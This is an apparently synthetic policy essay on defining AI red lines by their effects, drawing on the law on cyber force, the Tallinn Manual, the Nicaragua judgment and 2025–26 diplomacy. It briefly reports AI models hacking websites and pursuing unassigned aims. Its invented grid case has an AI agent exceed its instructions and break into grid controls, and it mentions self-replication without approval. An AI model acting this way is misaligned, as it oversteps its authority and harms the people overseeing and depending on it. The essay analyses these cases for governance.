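# Defining AI red lines by their effects: lessons from the law on cyber operations

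## The law on force, the Tallinn Manual and the call for AI red lines

An AI red line is a limit on what artificial intelligence may do, or what people may use it for, that states or companies agree never to cross. Scientists have called for such limits since at least 2024, and several governments now use similar language. But a limit is of little use unless the parties can tell when someone has crossed it, and discussion of how to tell is still at an early stage for AI. International lawyers have worked since the late 1990s on the comparable problem of when a cyber operation, meaning a hostile act through computer networks, counts as force between states. Most of them settled on judging the operation by its consequences, whatever technique the attacker used, but they still disagree about which consequences are serious enough.

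### Three treaty articles

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) explain in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (*jus ad bellum* is the law on resorting to force) that an act falls under this rule only if the law treats it as a state's own, a finding called attribution. This usually means the state's armed forces or intelligence services carried out the act, or a private group did so under the state's "instructions, direction, or control".

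The main exception is in Article 51. A state may defend itself, and others may help it, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Most states and the International Court of Justice reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that every use of force qualifies. On the majority view, a state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

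Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty builds on Article 51. The allies agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each promises to assist with "such action as it deems necessary". Each ally decides whether that includes armed force. The duty to assist therefore depends on whether an event counts as an "armed attack".

### Estonia and the Tallinn Manual

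In 1999, American military lawyers began asking how these rules apply to computers. That year the Department of Defense's general counsel published a first assessment and the US Naval War College held a conference on the subject. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most of the field went back to conventional war. In 2007, hostile cyber operations, most of them launched from Russian territory, hit targets across Estonia, which had been a NATO member for three years. Schmitt and Pakkam write that government legal advisers "had no ready answers" to whether Russia had used force against Estonia, or whether the operations were an armed attack, so that Article 5 applied.

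Cyber operations were less obviously a use of force than an explosion or troops crossing a border. Even lawyers who accepted that computer code could amount to force had no agreed standard for how much harm it had to do. The phrase "from Russian territory" also described where an operation came from without establishing who was responsible. A year later, Russia and Georgia went to war, cyber operations accompanied the fighting, and the same advisers had to work out how the laws of war applied to those operations.

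In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, then a new institution in Tallinn, Estonia, launched a project to work out how international law applies to cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, directed the project and recounts its history in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. In 2013 an International Group of Experts published the first *Tallinn Manual*, a set of rules with commentary on the resort to force and the conduct of war. A new group added the law of peacetime in *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) and kept the substance of the earlier rules on force. In 2022 Schmitt said a third edition was under way, with the law on force again central.

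The experts quickly and unanimously agreed that Article 2(4) covers cyber operations. They relied in part on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that the Charter's rules apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". They found it harder to decide how severe an operation must be to count as a use of force. For this they used a test of "scale and effects" from an earlier judgment of the Court and a list of factors that Schmitt had proposed in a 1999 article. Both groups were divided over whether an operation that breaks nothing and injures nobody can ever be an armed attack.

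The manual binds no one. Its authors were experts, and an expert cannot commit a government, however distinguished the panel or its sponsor.

### How states make the law

States make international law by concluding treaties and through custom. A rule of customary law can form when states act consistently out of a belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law requires or permits what they do. States also decide what existing rules mean. If they come to share a reading of Article 2(4) over time, that reading can bind all states. Until then, Schmitt and Pakkam explain, each state has some room to interpret the rule for itself, provided it does so in good faith and keeps to the rule's object and purpose.

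This is why lawyers pay close attention to national positions, in which governments state how they think international law applies to cyber operations. A growing number of states have published one since 2017. Schmitt and Pakkam count them as *opinio juris* and also as "verbal practice". The second label fairly reflects their limits, because a position paper records what a ministry is willing to say in calm conditions, and what the same government does after an attack is separate evidence.

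Schmitt and Pakkam also find that the positions tend to rely on the manual. Because Schmitt directed the manual, this claim needs checking, and the texts he quotes partly support it. Germany expressly shares the manual's view of where force begins, and the Dutch government endorses the manual's factors while noting that they are not binding criteria. But Schmitt's Lieber Institute survey also shows that, as of 2022, most states had not addressed the threshold question at all.

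States have also spoken collectively, through six UN Groups of Governmental Experts. The groups that reported in 2013, 2015 and 2021, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that the UN Charter applies to what states do with computers, and the General Assembly endorsed all three reports. The 2021 report repeated the language of Article 2(4) almost word for word, but it was more guarded on self-defence. It noted the "inherent right" of states to take measures under the Charter, a phrase from Article 51, but left out the term "self-defence". A dispute over including that term was one reason the 2016–17 group ended without a report. Because every conclusion needed consensus, the groups could say that key rules apply but almost nothing about how.

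More than twenty years of work produced firm agreement that the prohibition on force applies to cyber operations, but not on when an operation breaches it. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, every state that has addressed the second question looks to the operation's consequences, and no state disputes the clear cases, which involve substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects.

### The call for AI red lines

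Cyber lawyers began with an existing rule in the 1945 UN Charter and argued about how far it applied. No comparable rule on AI binds all the major powers, so advocates of red lines are asking states to write one.

Scientists made an early attempt to set red lines in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together senior researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do, including copying itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The signatories called the list incomplete. They also wanted developers to have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and governments to register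 AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They give examples without endorsing any, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

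The campaign's timetable is more modest than its headline demand. The organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 states might start a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or issue a ministerial statement that opens talks on a treaty. Either would still be some distance from an agreement in operation. The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to the safety of children, came up at each of their workshops. That is encouraging, but agreeing on the areas of risk is the easy part, as the UN expert groups found with cyber operations.

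### Where governments stood in 2026

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). He attributed their concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and pursued aims that no human had given them.

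On 23 September the Security Council discussed AI and international security, and heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Amodei came closest to naming a red line when he called for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, together with common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents. France called for an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed any global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's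 *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Because OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading American AI developers, a regime without the United States would leave out much of the AI development it was meant to govern.

Other governments issued their own texts. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced models, backed by 22 leaders. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want UN members to explore an institution that would, among other tasks, bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, but they do not define those thresholds. A few days later, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). On 9 November, nine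 governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They promised common methods of evaluation and saw value in aligning how they classify serious incidents, but they did not prohibit anything. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

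A recent agreement between the United States and China shows how loose an agreed limit can be. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same report includes the Chinese state agency's broader and vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The two sides would therefore have no common text to consult if they disagreed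 about whether one had broken it, and nobody has said which military actions are major. The two governments had been discussing a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents since September, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with no plan to negotiate rules there. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Gill had said beforehand that this framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres's remarks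 on groundwork may be more useful to anyone drafting a red line. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents.

In the following days, politicians called for limits on AI in stronger terms, but the timetable for an agreement slipped. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept. The first is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This principle is hard to oppose, but it would do little to settle whether a particular event broke an agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that Burnham hopes to conclude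 a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and that he needs American and Chinese assent. EU ministers called for a global agreement on 1 December. With weeks left before the Global Call's deadline, the agreement it asks for still seemed unlikely to arrive in time.

American resistance explains much of this, but a treaty would be hard to draft even without it. Governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, as Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, and the gap is widest between rich and poor countries. An invented example, the grid case, illustrates the drafting problem. The electricity fails across part of a country after someone tampers with the computers that run the grid. In one version, a foreign state's cyber unit did it. In the other, a private foreign developer's AI agent did it,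 without orders from any government. The victim says that this crossed a line. The other side replies that the harm was too small, that it was an accident, or that somebody else was responsible. What must a definition contain for two hostile parties to agree that someone crossed the line?

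## Defining a breach by means, by target or by effects

The facts of the grid case are all invented. An intruder breaks into the computers that run a regional power grid and stops the supply for five days. The intrusion damages no equipment, but the outage leads to eight deaths and costs businesses $1.4 billion. In version A, the intruder is a state's cyber unit. In version B, it is a private developer's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) that has exceeded its instructions.

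People in the region suffer the same harm either way, but whether somebody broke a rule depends on what the rule treats as the breach. For cyber force, lawyers have proposed defining the breach by the instrument used, the target or the effects.

### Three approaches to cyber force

Under the instrument approach, an operation is force only if its means resemble a weapon in the ordinary sense. This is mostly the traditional reading of the UN Charter applied to computers, and few writers have defended it as a complete account of cyber force. Its best support is Article 41, which lists measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order. These include interrupting telegraph, radio and "other means of communication", and cutting a country's network connections looks like a modern equivalent. The approach is easy to apply, since a lawyer only has to identify the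 tool. It is weakest when code causes the same harm as a bomb. A missile strike that blacked out the region and led to eight deaths would be force, but an intrusion with the same results would not.

The target approach treats any intrusion into systems that a country depends on, such as power, water or banking, as a use of force, whether or not it causes harm. The American lawyers Walter Gary Sharp and Eric Talbot Jensen argued for versions of it. Sharp held in a 1999 book that breaking into such systems is itself a sign of hostile intent, which can justify self-defence. Jensen argued in 2002 that states should be free to defend critical infrastructure actively even before they know who is attacking. Their position makes sense because an engineer who finds an intruder in a power grid cannot tell whether he came to look around or to switch off the power. But it works badly for espionage, because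 a spy who only copies the grid's maintenance plans would have used force. On the American view that every use of force is an armed attack, the victim could then respond with military force.

Under the effects approach, a lawyer judges an operation by what it did, regardless of the tool used or the system targeted. Its main proponents are Michael Schmitt and the *Tallinn Manual* experts. The approach is weakest on dormant code, because if the intruder has planted a program in the grid's computers but not yet run it, there is no harm to assess. Lawyers can also disagree about the grid case itself, because the outage was serious but caused no physical damage.

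### Why effects prevailed

In 1996, before most lawyers were thinking about computers, the International Court of Justice removed the main support for the instrument approach. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In paragraph 39 of its opinion, a passage the Tallinn experts later relied on, the Court reasoned that the Charter's provisions on force cover all weapons because they mention no specific one. If those provisions apply whether or not a weapon is nuclear, it is hard to see why they should apply only to weapons that explode.

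Still, the paragraph is quoted often and proves less than that suggests. The Court was describing cases in which somebody has plainly used force and only the weapon is in doubt. It did not say that effects are the test, and nothing in the paragraph rules out a test based on targets. A determined defender of the instrument approach could even reply that code is not a weapon.

The Dutch foreign minister told parliament in 2019 that whether the prohibition applies to a cyber operation depends on the operation's effects, not on how they are achieved. In a position paper of March 2021, Germany cited paragraph 39 and put the emphasis "on the effects rather than on the means used". Schmitt and Pakkam list Finland, Italy, Norway and Poland among the other states that treat consequences as decisive. They also quote the United States, but in the quoted passage it describes each assessment only as "fact-specific",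 which is a weaker commitment.

Germany has said that effects come first, but in practice it still counts the means and the target as evidence. Its criteria begin with the severity and immediacy of the harm, and also include how deeply the operation intruded into foreign systems and how well organised it was. These last two must measure something other than harm, because a clumsy operation and a disciplined one could cause the same blackout.

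The effects approach probably also served governments' own interests. Germany observes that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations so far fall outside the scope of force, and a test based on effects keeps them there. A test based on targets would classify many routine intrusions as unlawful force, including those by states that spy on each other's networks and want to continue.

None of the three approaches reaches the developer in version B, because no state is responsible for the AI agent.

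### Sorting the proposed AI red lines

The drafters of an AI agreement would not face that limit. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* expect states to write any treaty into national law, which would then bind developers. The drafters are also free to choose what a breach should depend on. Proposals so far use five kinds of test, and several combine different kinds in one sentence.

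A line can depend on a **technical feature** of the system. Computing power is the familiar example. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records another, from a closed discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025, part of the Athens Roundtable conference series. Some of them wanted to ban "autonomous real-time updating of model weights" (weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned). That definition is means-based, because the ban would cover a harmless system that learns this way and miss a harmful one that does not.

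A **capability** line depends on what a system can do. The same experts discussed a rule that publicly deployed systems "must not be able to generate" child sexual abuse material. A developer would breach this rule by releasing a system with that ability, even if nobody ever used the ability.

A **conduct-based** line depends on what a system actually does. The Global Call gives the example of systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. A ban on self-replication could also be conduct-based, so that a breach occurs when a system makes an unauthorised copy of itself. But the Global Call would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. Under that wording, a laboratory test could show a breach, and a developer whose model could copy itself would be in breach even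 if the model had never done so.

**Use** lines restrict what people do with a system. The campaign's clearest example is a ban on delegating "nuclear launch authority" to AI. Some of the Athens experts' proposals resemble the target approach in cyber law, because access alone would be a breach. They would forbid advanced models "direct access to or executive control over" critical infrastructure, so AI could recommend an action on the grid but a human would always have to carry it out.

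An **outcome** line depends on the harm itself. It is the type of line closest to the effects approach, and also the rarest. Neither the campaign nor the Athens report gives an example that states how much harm would breach the line.

National law shows the same imbalance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI, some of them in guidance or unpassed bills. It classifies 90 as bans on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. About half of the use bans are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The count excludes the United States and China, and all defence and national security rules.

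The evidence needed also depends on the kind of ban. As Schwab and colleagues explain, a ban on a capability calls for testing before release, a ban on a use calls for policing conduct, and a ban on an outcome calls for incident reports and liability. About 56 per cent of the prohibitions in the collection do not specify who would notice a breach, and none defines the level of capability at which it takes effect. Negotiators who want a capability line would therefore find no threshold to copy in these countries' laws, though those who want an outcome line would have 13 examples to start from.

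Even the term "red line" is defined in different ways. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined it for respondents as a threshold of unacceptable capability, regardless of any safeguards, but warned that no definition is universally accepted. The Global Call also applies the term to uses of AI. Two governments could therefore both support "red lines" in good faith but expect different treaties.

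### Why limits on computing power go out of date

The most exact figures in AI law concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's executive order on AI also used 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer may lawfully exceed all of these figures, which only determine who has to do more testing or reporting, so none of them is a red line.

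Compute thresholds are practical because a developer knows the figure in advance and an outsider can check it against chips and data centres. Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that such rules are justified by harm but triggered by an input. Biden's order, for instance, cited the danger of biological and chemical weapons and of cyberattacks, but identified the dangerous models by size and computing power.

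The link between computing power and danger weakens every year, because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central estimate, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. At the ends of the range, the wait would be about 17 or 47 months. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, so the present rate may differ, but with any steady improvement, the capability a legislature meant to regulate will eventually require less compute than the fixed threshold it set.

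Small specialised systems were never above the threshold. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips about 14 times less powerful than NVIDIA's H200, a high-end AI processor. They also mention a Chinese dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

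In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts, who were most divided over whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute. They widely agreed, however, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. In a parallel public consultation, one respondent warned that a figure set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high would become "a decorative measure". A regulator can adjust the figure as techniques improve, but amending a treaty between rivals takes much longer. Compute is therefore a poor basis for a red line, even if it remains a sensible way to choose which models to examine.

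### Whether the campaign's examples are lines at all

Other kinds of red line avoid this problem only if somebody can tell where they are. In a public exchange online, a critic argued that a red line needs an identifiable trigger that sets off drastic action, and that almost none of the Global Call's examples qualify. The critic said that people already use AI for mass surveillance and for impersonating humans, that AI systems had arguably already crossed the line on weapons of mass destruction, and that models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, with no natural stopping point. The critic also invented some deliberately bad red lines, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of "any substantial fraction" of the population, and asked how the campaign's own red lines differed.

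Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and is one of the campaign's lead organisers, replied that the call was the first step and finding the best lines the second. He accepted that lines on AI behaviour have grey areas, but thought the lack of a natural threshold was a reason to agree on an artificial one. He argued that in aviation and nuclear power, a limit such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year is arbitrary and works because everyone accepts it. The treaty would not need to include the figures, since a technical body could set and revise them as the science changed. He also cited thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy as evidence that more exact wording is possible.

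The critic is right about the present wording. The campaign would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyber agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and a supplier of ordinary security-testing software might wonder whether that includes its product. The organisers have since specified that the example covers attacks that an AI system carries out from start to finish against well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This is more specific, but governments could still disagree about whose patching cycles to measure.

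Segerie is right that a line can be arbitrary and still useful. His comparison with aviation is less convincing, because aviation engineers can estimate risk from long records of flights and component failures. AI has no such record for catastrophes, and a respondent in the consultation by Schuett and colleagues complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Letting a technical body set the figures would help keep them up to date with the technology, but governments would then have to sign before they know where the line is, and those already suspicious of international regulation may refuse.

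### A proposal to define weaponization by effects

Gupta and Reddie propose bringing effects directly into AI rules by defining AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm. The definition also covers systems that create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or that materially help someone to do any of these things. It does not depend on computing power, so a small model that finds targets reliably could count as a weapon, while a huge one in harmless use might not.

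They take the idea from international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight once a war has begun. Those rules require states to review a new weapon before using it, and the review considers the weapon's foreseeable effects as well as its physical make-up. The Charter's rules on force are a different body of law, but the reasoning is similar.

Because the definition uses the word "or", capability alone is enough to meet it. A system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended. Gupta and Reddie include capability because intent is hard to prove and because waiting for misuse does not prevent it. They would test for capability, for example by checking whether a model can write a working exploit for flawed software in a sealed environment. For such a system, their proposal works as a capability threshold, and effects determine which capabilities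 to test.

The definition would also be very broad as a red line. It sets no minimum amount of harm, and Gupta and Reddie include intelligence analysis and logistics under "asymmetric advantage" when these plausibly change the outcome of a war. Few armed forces would agree never to cross that line. The definition is better suited to its original purpose of deciding which systems deserve export controls and close testing.

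### The grid case under each definition

The table applies each kind of definition to the two versions. Its entries for AI red lines are based on an assumed agreement that binds both states and private developers. The facts of version A leave open whether the cyber unit used AI. If the unit did not, an AI red line does not apply.

| What the breach depends on | Version A: a state's cyber unit | Version B: a developer's AI agent |
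|---|---|---|
| Instrument (cyber law) | Not force, because nobody used a conventional weapon | Not force, and no state is responsible |
| Target (cyber law) | Force from the moment of entry | Not force, because no state is responsible |
| Effects (cyber law) | Arguable: eight deaths and a long outage, but no physical damage | Not force, because no state is responsible |
| Technical feature, such as training compute | A breach only if the unit used a model above the figure | Depends on how the developer trained the model, and the outage is irrelevant |
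| Capability to disable a grid | A breach if the unit used a system with that ability | A breach before the outage, whether or not anyone had tested for the ability |
| Conduct, such as unauthorised access by AI | A breach if an AI system made the entry | A breach at entry, even if the power had stayed on |
| Use of AI to attack infrastructure | A breach if the unit used AI | Doubtful, because nobody chose this use |
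| Outcome above a stated level of harm | A breach if AI caused the harm and it exceeds the stated level | A breach if the harm exceeds the stated level |

Use bans are the most common kind in the national rules that Schwab and colleagues collected, but they fit version B badly. The developer gave the agent some other task, so the developer can truthfully say that it never used AI to attack a power grid. A ban on giving AI agents any access to grid controls would not help much either if the agent broke in without permission. The conduct-based line fits better because it depends on the agent's entry, whether or not a human decided to attack. But it would also treat a five-day blackout and an agent's brief, harmless entry into the wrong server as the same breach.

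An outcome line separates those two events if the parties have written down a level of harm, as some AI statutes already do. If the agreed level were five deaths or $1 billion in losses, version B would be a breach on either count. If it were fifty deaths or the destruction of equipment, the developer would not have crossed the line. If it were five deaths alone, the developer's lawyers would first ask whether the agent or the hospital's failed generator killed the eight people who died.

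## The scale-and-effects test and its two thresholds

A red line defined by outcomes needs a stated level of harm. The law on the use of force has never set that level as a number. It uses the phrase "scale and effects", which comes from a 1986 judgment about guerrilla warfare in Central America. Lawyers now use the phrase for two different thresholds.

### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. It also laid mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. Nicaragua sued, and the United States answered that it was helping to defend El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica because Nicaragua was supplying rebels and raiding across borders. That argument could succeed only if Nicaragua had committed an armed attack, so the International Court of Justice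 (1986) had to decide what an armed attack is.

In paragraph 191 of the judgment, the judges separated "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. Under paragraph 195, a state that sends irregular fighters across a border commits an armed attack if the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have counted as one rather than as a "mere frontier incident" had regular soldiers carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. But in paragraph 228 the judges held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contras, even though neither involves shooting. Paying the contras was not force, though it was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

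Each side had accused the other of arming rebels, and the judges' rulings on the two accusations were consistent. A state that arms another country's rebels can be using unlawful force. But even at its peak, the flow of weapons to El Salvador's rebels would not have been an armed attack, whoever was behind it, so it gave the United States no right to fight in El Salvador's defence.

The judges gave no numbers. Their test was a comparison from the start, but a narrow one in which the fighting stayed the same and irregulars replaced soldiers. Cyber lawyers change the instrument instead, and it is harder to compare a rifle raid with a computer program than with another rifle raid.

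### How the test moved down to the use of force

The Tallinn experts turned the judgment into two rules. The rules first appeared as Rules 11 and 13 of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), part of a project launched by CCDCOE, the NATO centre in Tallinn. The second group of experts kept them as Rules 69 and 71 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*.

Rule 71 closely follows the Court. A state may defend itself against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack, and whether an operation amounts to one "depends on its scale and effects". Rule 69 sets the lower threshold, for the use of force. A cyber operation meets it if its scale and effects are "comparable to non-cyber operations" that count as a use of force.

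The Court had not used scale and effects to identify uses of force. As Schmitt and Pakkam explain, the experts reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force, so it made sense to assess both the same way. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have since given the same reason.

The reasoning is weaker than it looks. In paragraph 195 the judges were comparing cases in which somebody had plainly used force, and asking whether there was enough of it to count as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam acknowledge that the test comes from the law of self-defence, and observe that no state has objected to borrowing it. This is a respectable answer, since states decide what the Charter means and may adopt a reading whatever its origin. But it leaves the experts with only the word "comparable" in Rule 69 to tell force from other kinds of harm.

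### Separating scale from effects

The experts called scale the quantitative part of the test and effects the qualitative part. In the grid case, scale would cover the size of the region and the five days without power, while effects would cover the kinds of harm, such as death and lost business.

The African Union divides scale from effects differently than the Tallinn experts do. Its common position, adopted in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 member states and quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, defines scale by how long an attack lasted, what and where its targets were, and "the types of weapons used". It defines effects by the extent of the damage. In the grid case, the eight deaths and their number would therefore both fall under effects, whereas the Tallinn experts would put the number under scale. Australia's position is closer to the experts'. It uses "scale" for how serious or extensive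 the harm is, and "effects" for the damage, injury or death.

These differences may rarely change a result, because everybody weighs scale and effects together. The African Union's mention of weapons matters more, because it makes the weapon part of a test that was supposed to make it irrelevant. Anyone drafting an AI red line would be safer avoiding the phrase "scale and effects" and stating separately which kinds of harm count and how much of each is needed.

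### The comparison rule, premise by premise

Rule 69 asks whether a cyber operation had results like those of a conventional operation that would be force. Written out in full, the argument for it is:

1. The Charter forbids force whatever the weapon.
2. Some conventional operations, such as bombing a power station, are force beyond dispute.
3. They are force because of their results.
4. A cyber operation can have the same results.
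5. Such a cyber operation is therefore force as well.

The Court's opinion on nuclear weapons supports the premise about weapons, and nobody disputes the one about the bombing. Governments also accept that code can cause physical disasters. Poland's position mentions an aircraft accident, and Israel's mentions a train collision. The premise most open to doubt is that conventional operations count as force because of their results.

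Paragraph 228 of the Nicaragua judgment counts against the view that an act must itself cause physical harm to be a use of force. Teaching a rebel to fire a mortar does not in itself hurt anyone, but Schmitt and Pakkam point out that the Court treated arming and training the contras as force in themselves, without first requiring that the contras' own attacks be legally attributable to the United States.

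The judges must have been looking at the kind of help a state gave, because they treated arming rebels as force but not the "mere supply of funds". A difference in results cannot explain that distinction, since rebels can use the money to buy mortars and kill the same people. A defender of the premise could reply that arming rebels still causes harm indirectly. The judges did rely on General Assembly resolution 2625 of 1970, under which a state's part in another country's civil strife is unlawful force only when the strife itself involves force or the threat of it. But by that reasoning, funding the rebels should count as force too.

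The Tallinn experts accepted that a state can use force without directly using armed force itself. In their commentary in the CCDCOE manual, they write that a military aircraft entering another country's airspace without consent, as a platform for cyber espionage, can sometimes be a use of force even if it does no harm. France has applied the idea of indirect force to hackers. According to the Lieber Institute survey, the French armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that training or financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France could be a use of force. Its position on financing goes further than the Court's.

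Some acts with terrible results are also not force. Economic sanctions can hurt a country more than a single bomb, yet lawyers generally agreed before the cyber age that sanctions fall outside Article 2(4). Harmful results are therefore neither always necessary nor always sufficient for an act to count as force.

These examples do not refute the narrower premise that a state's operation is a use of force if it directly causes serious injury or physical destruction. This premise is enough for the clear cases under Rule 69, and it allows other operations to qualify on other grounds.

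For everything else, the experts listed eight factors, building on Schmitt's 1999 list. Four describe the operation's results: how severe the harm was, how soon it came, how directly it followed and how easily it can be measured. The other four describe the act itself, which is hard to reconcile with a pure effects test: how deeply the operation intruded, whether it had a military character, how closely a state was involved and whether the law normally permits acts of that type. Of the eight, only severity can settle the matter alone.

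The experts described the factors as "not formal legal criteria" but considerations likely to influence governments when they decide whether to call something force. A legal adviser planning an operation needs such a forecast, but a government accused of breaking an AI treaty would have good reason to object to being found in breach on the basis of what other governments were likely to say.

### Between force and armed attack

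On the majority view, a victim of force short of an armed attack may not reply with force. It still has several lawful responses inside this gap between the two thresholds:

- It can take unfriendly steps that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off trade that it has no duty to allow.
- It can take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful but which the law excuses because they aim to make the other state stop. They must be proportionate, and they need not be of the same kind, so a state may answer a cyber operation by suspending a treaty obligation.
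- It can plead necessity if it faces a grave and imminent peril, though the conditions are narrow.
- It can go to the Security Council, which may authorise force.

A victim's allies have fewer lawful responses than the victim does. The International Court of Justice held that the acts alleged against Nicaragua could at most have justified proportionate countermeasures by the victims themselves, not force by the United States. The Court expressly left open how far the direct victim might go. A minority of the Tallinn experts thought that a victim's countermeasures could amount to force below the level of an armed attack. If so, the gap between the two thresholds restrains allies more than victims.

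The United States denies that there is a gap between the two thresholds and holds that the size of an attack affects only the size of the lawful reply. The CCDCOE manual notes that a state taking this view must still show that its response was necessary and proportionate. The US view has some merit, because a gap lets an attacker know how much violence it can use before anyone may respond with force, and proportionality already bars a government from answering a skirmish with an invasion.

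But paragraph 191 plainly relies on two levels, and the Charter's drafters used different words in Articles 2(4) and 51. Schmitt, himself an American, calls the US position the "less supportable" one. The US position also makes Rule 69 far more dangerous to apply. When Washington calls an intrusion a use of force, it accuses another state of breaking the law, as most governments would, but it also claims a right to respond with force, on evidence that may be only a few days old.

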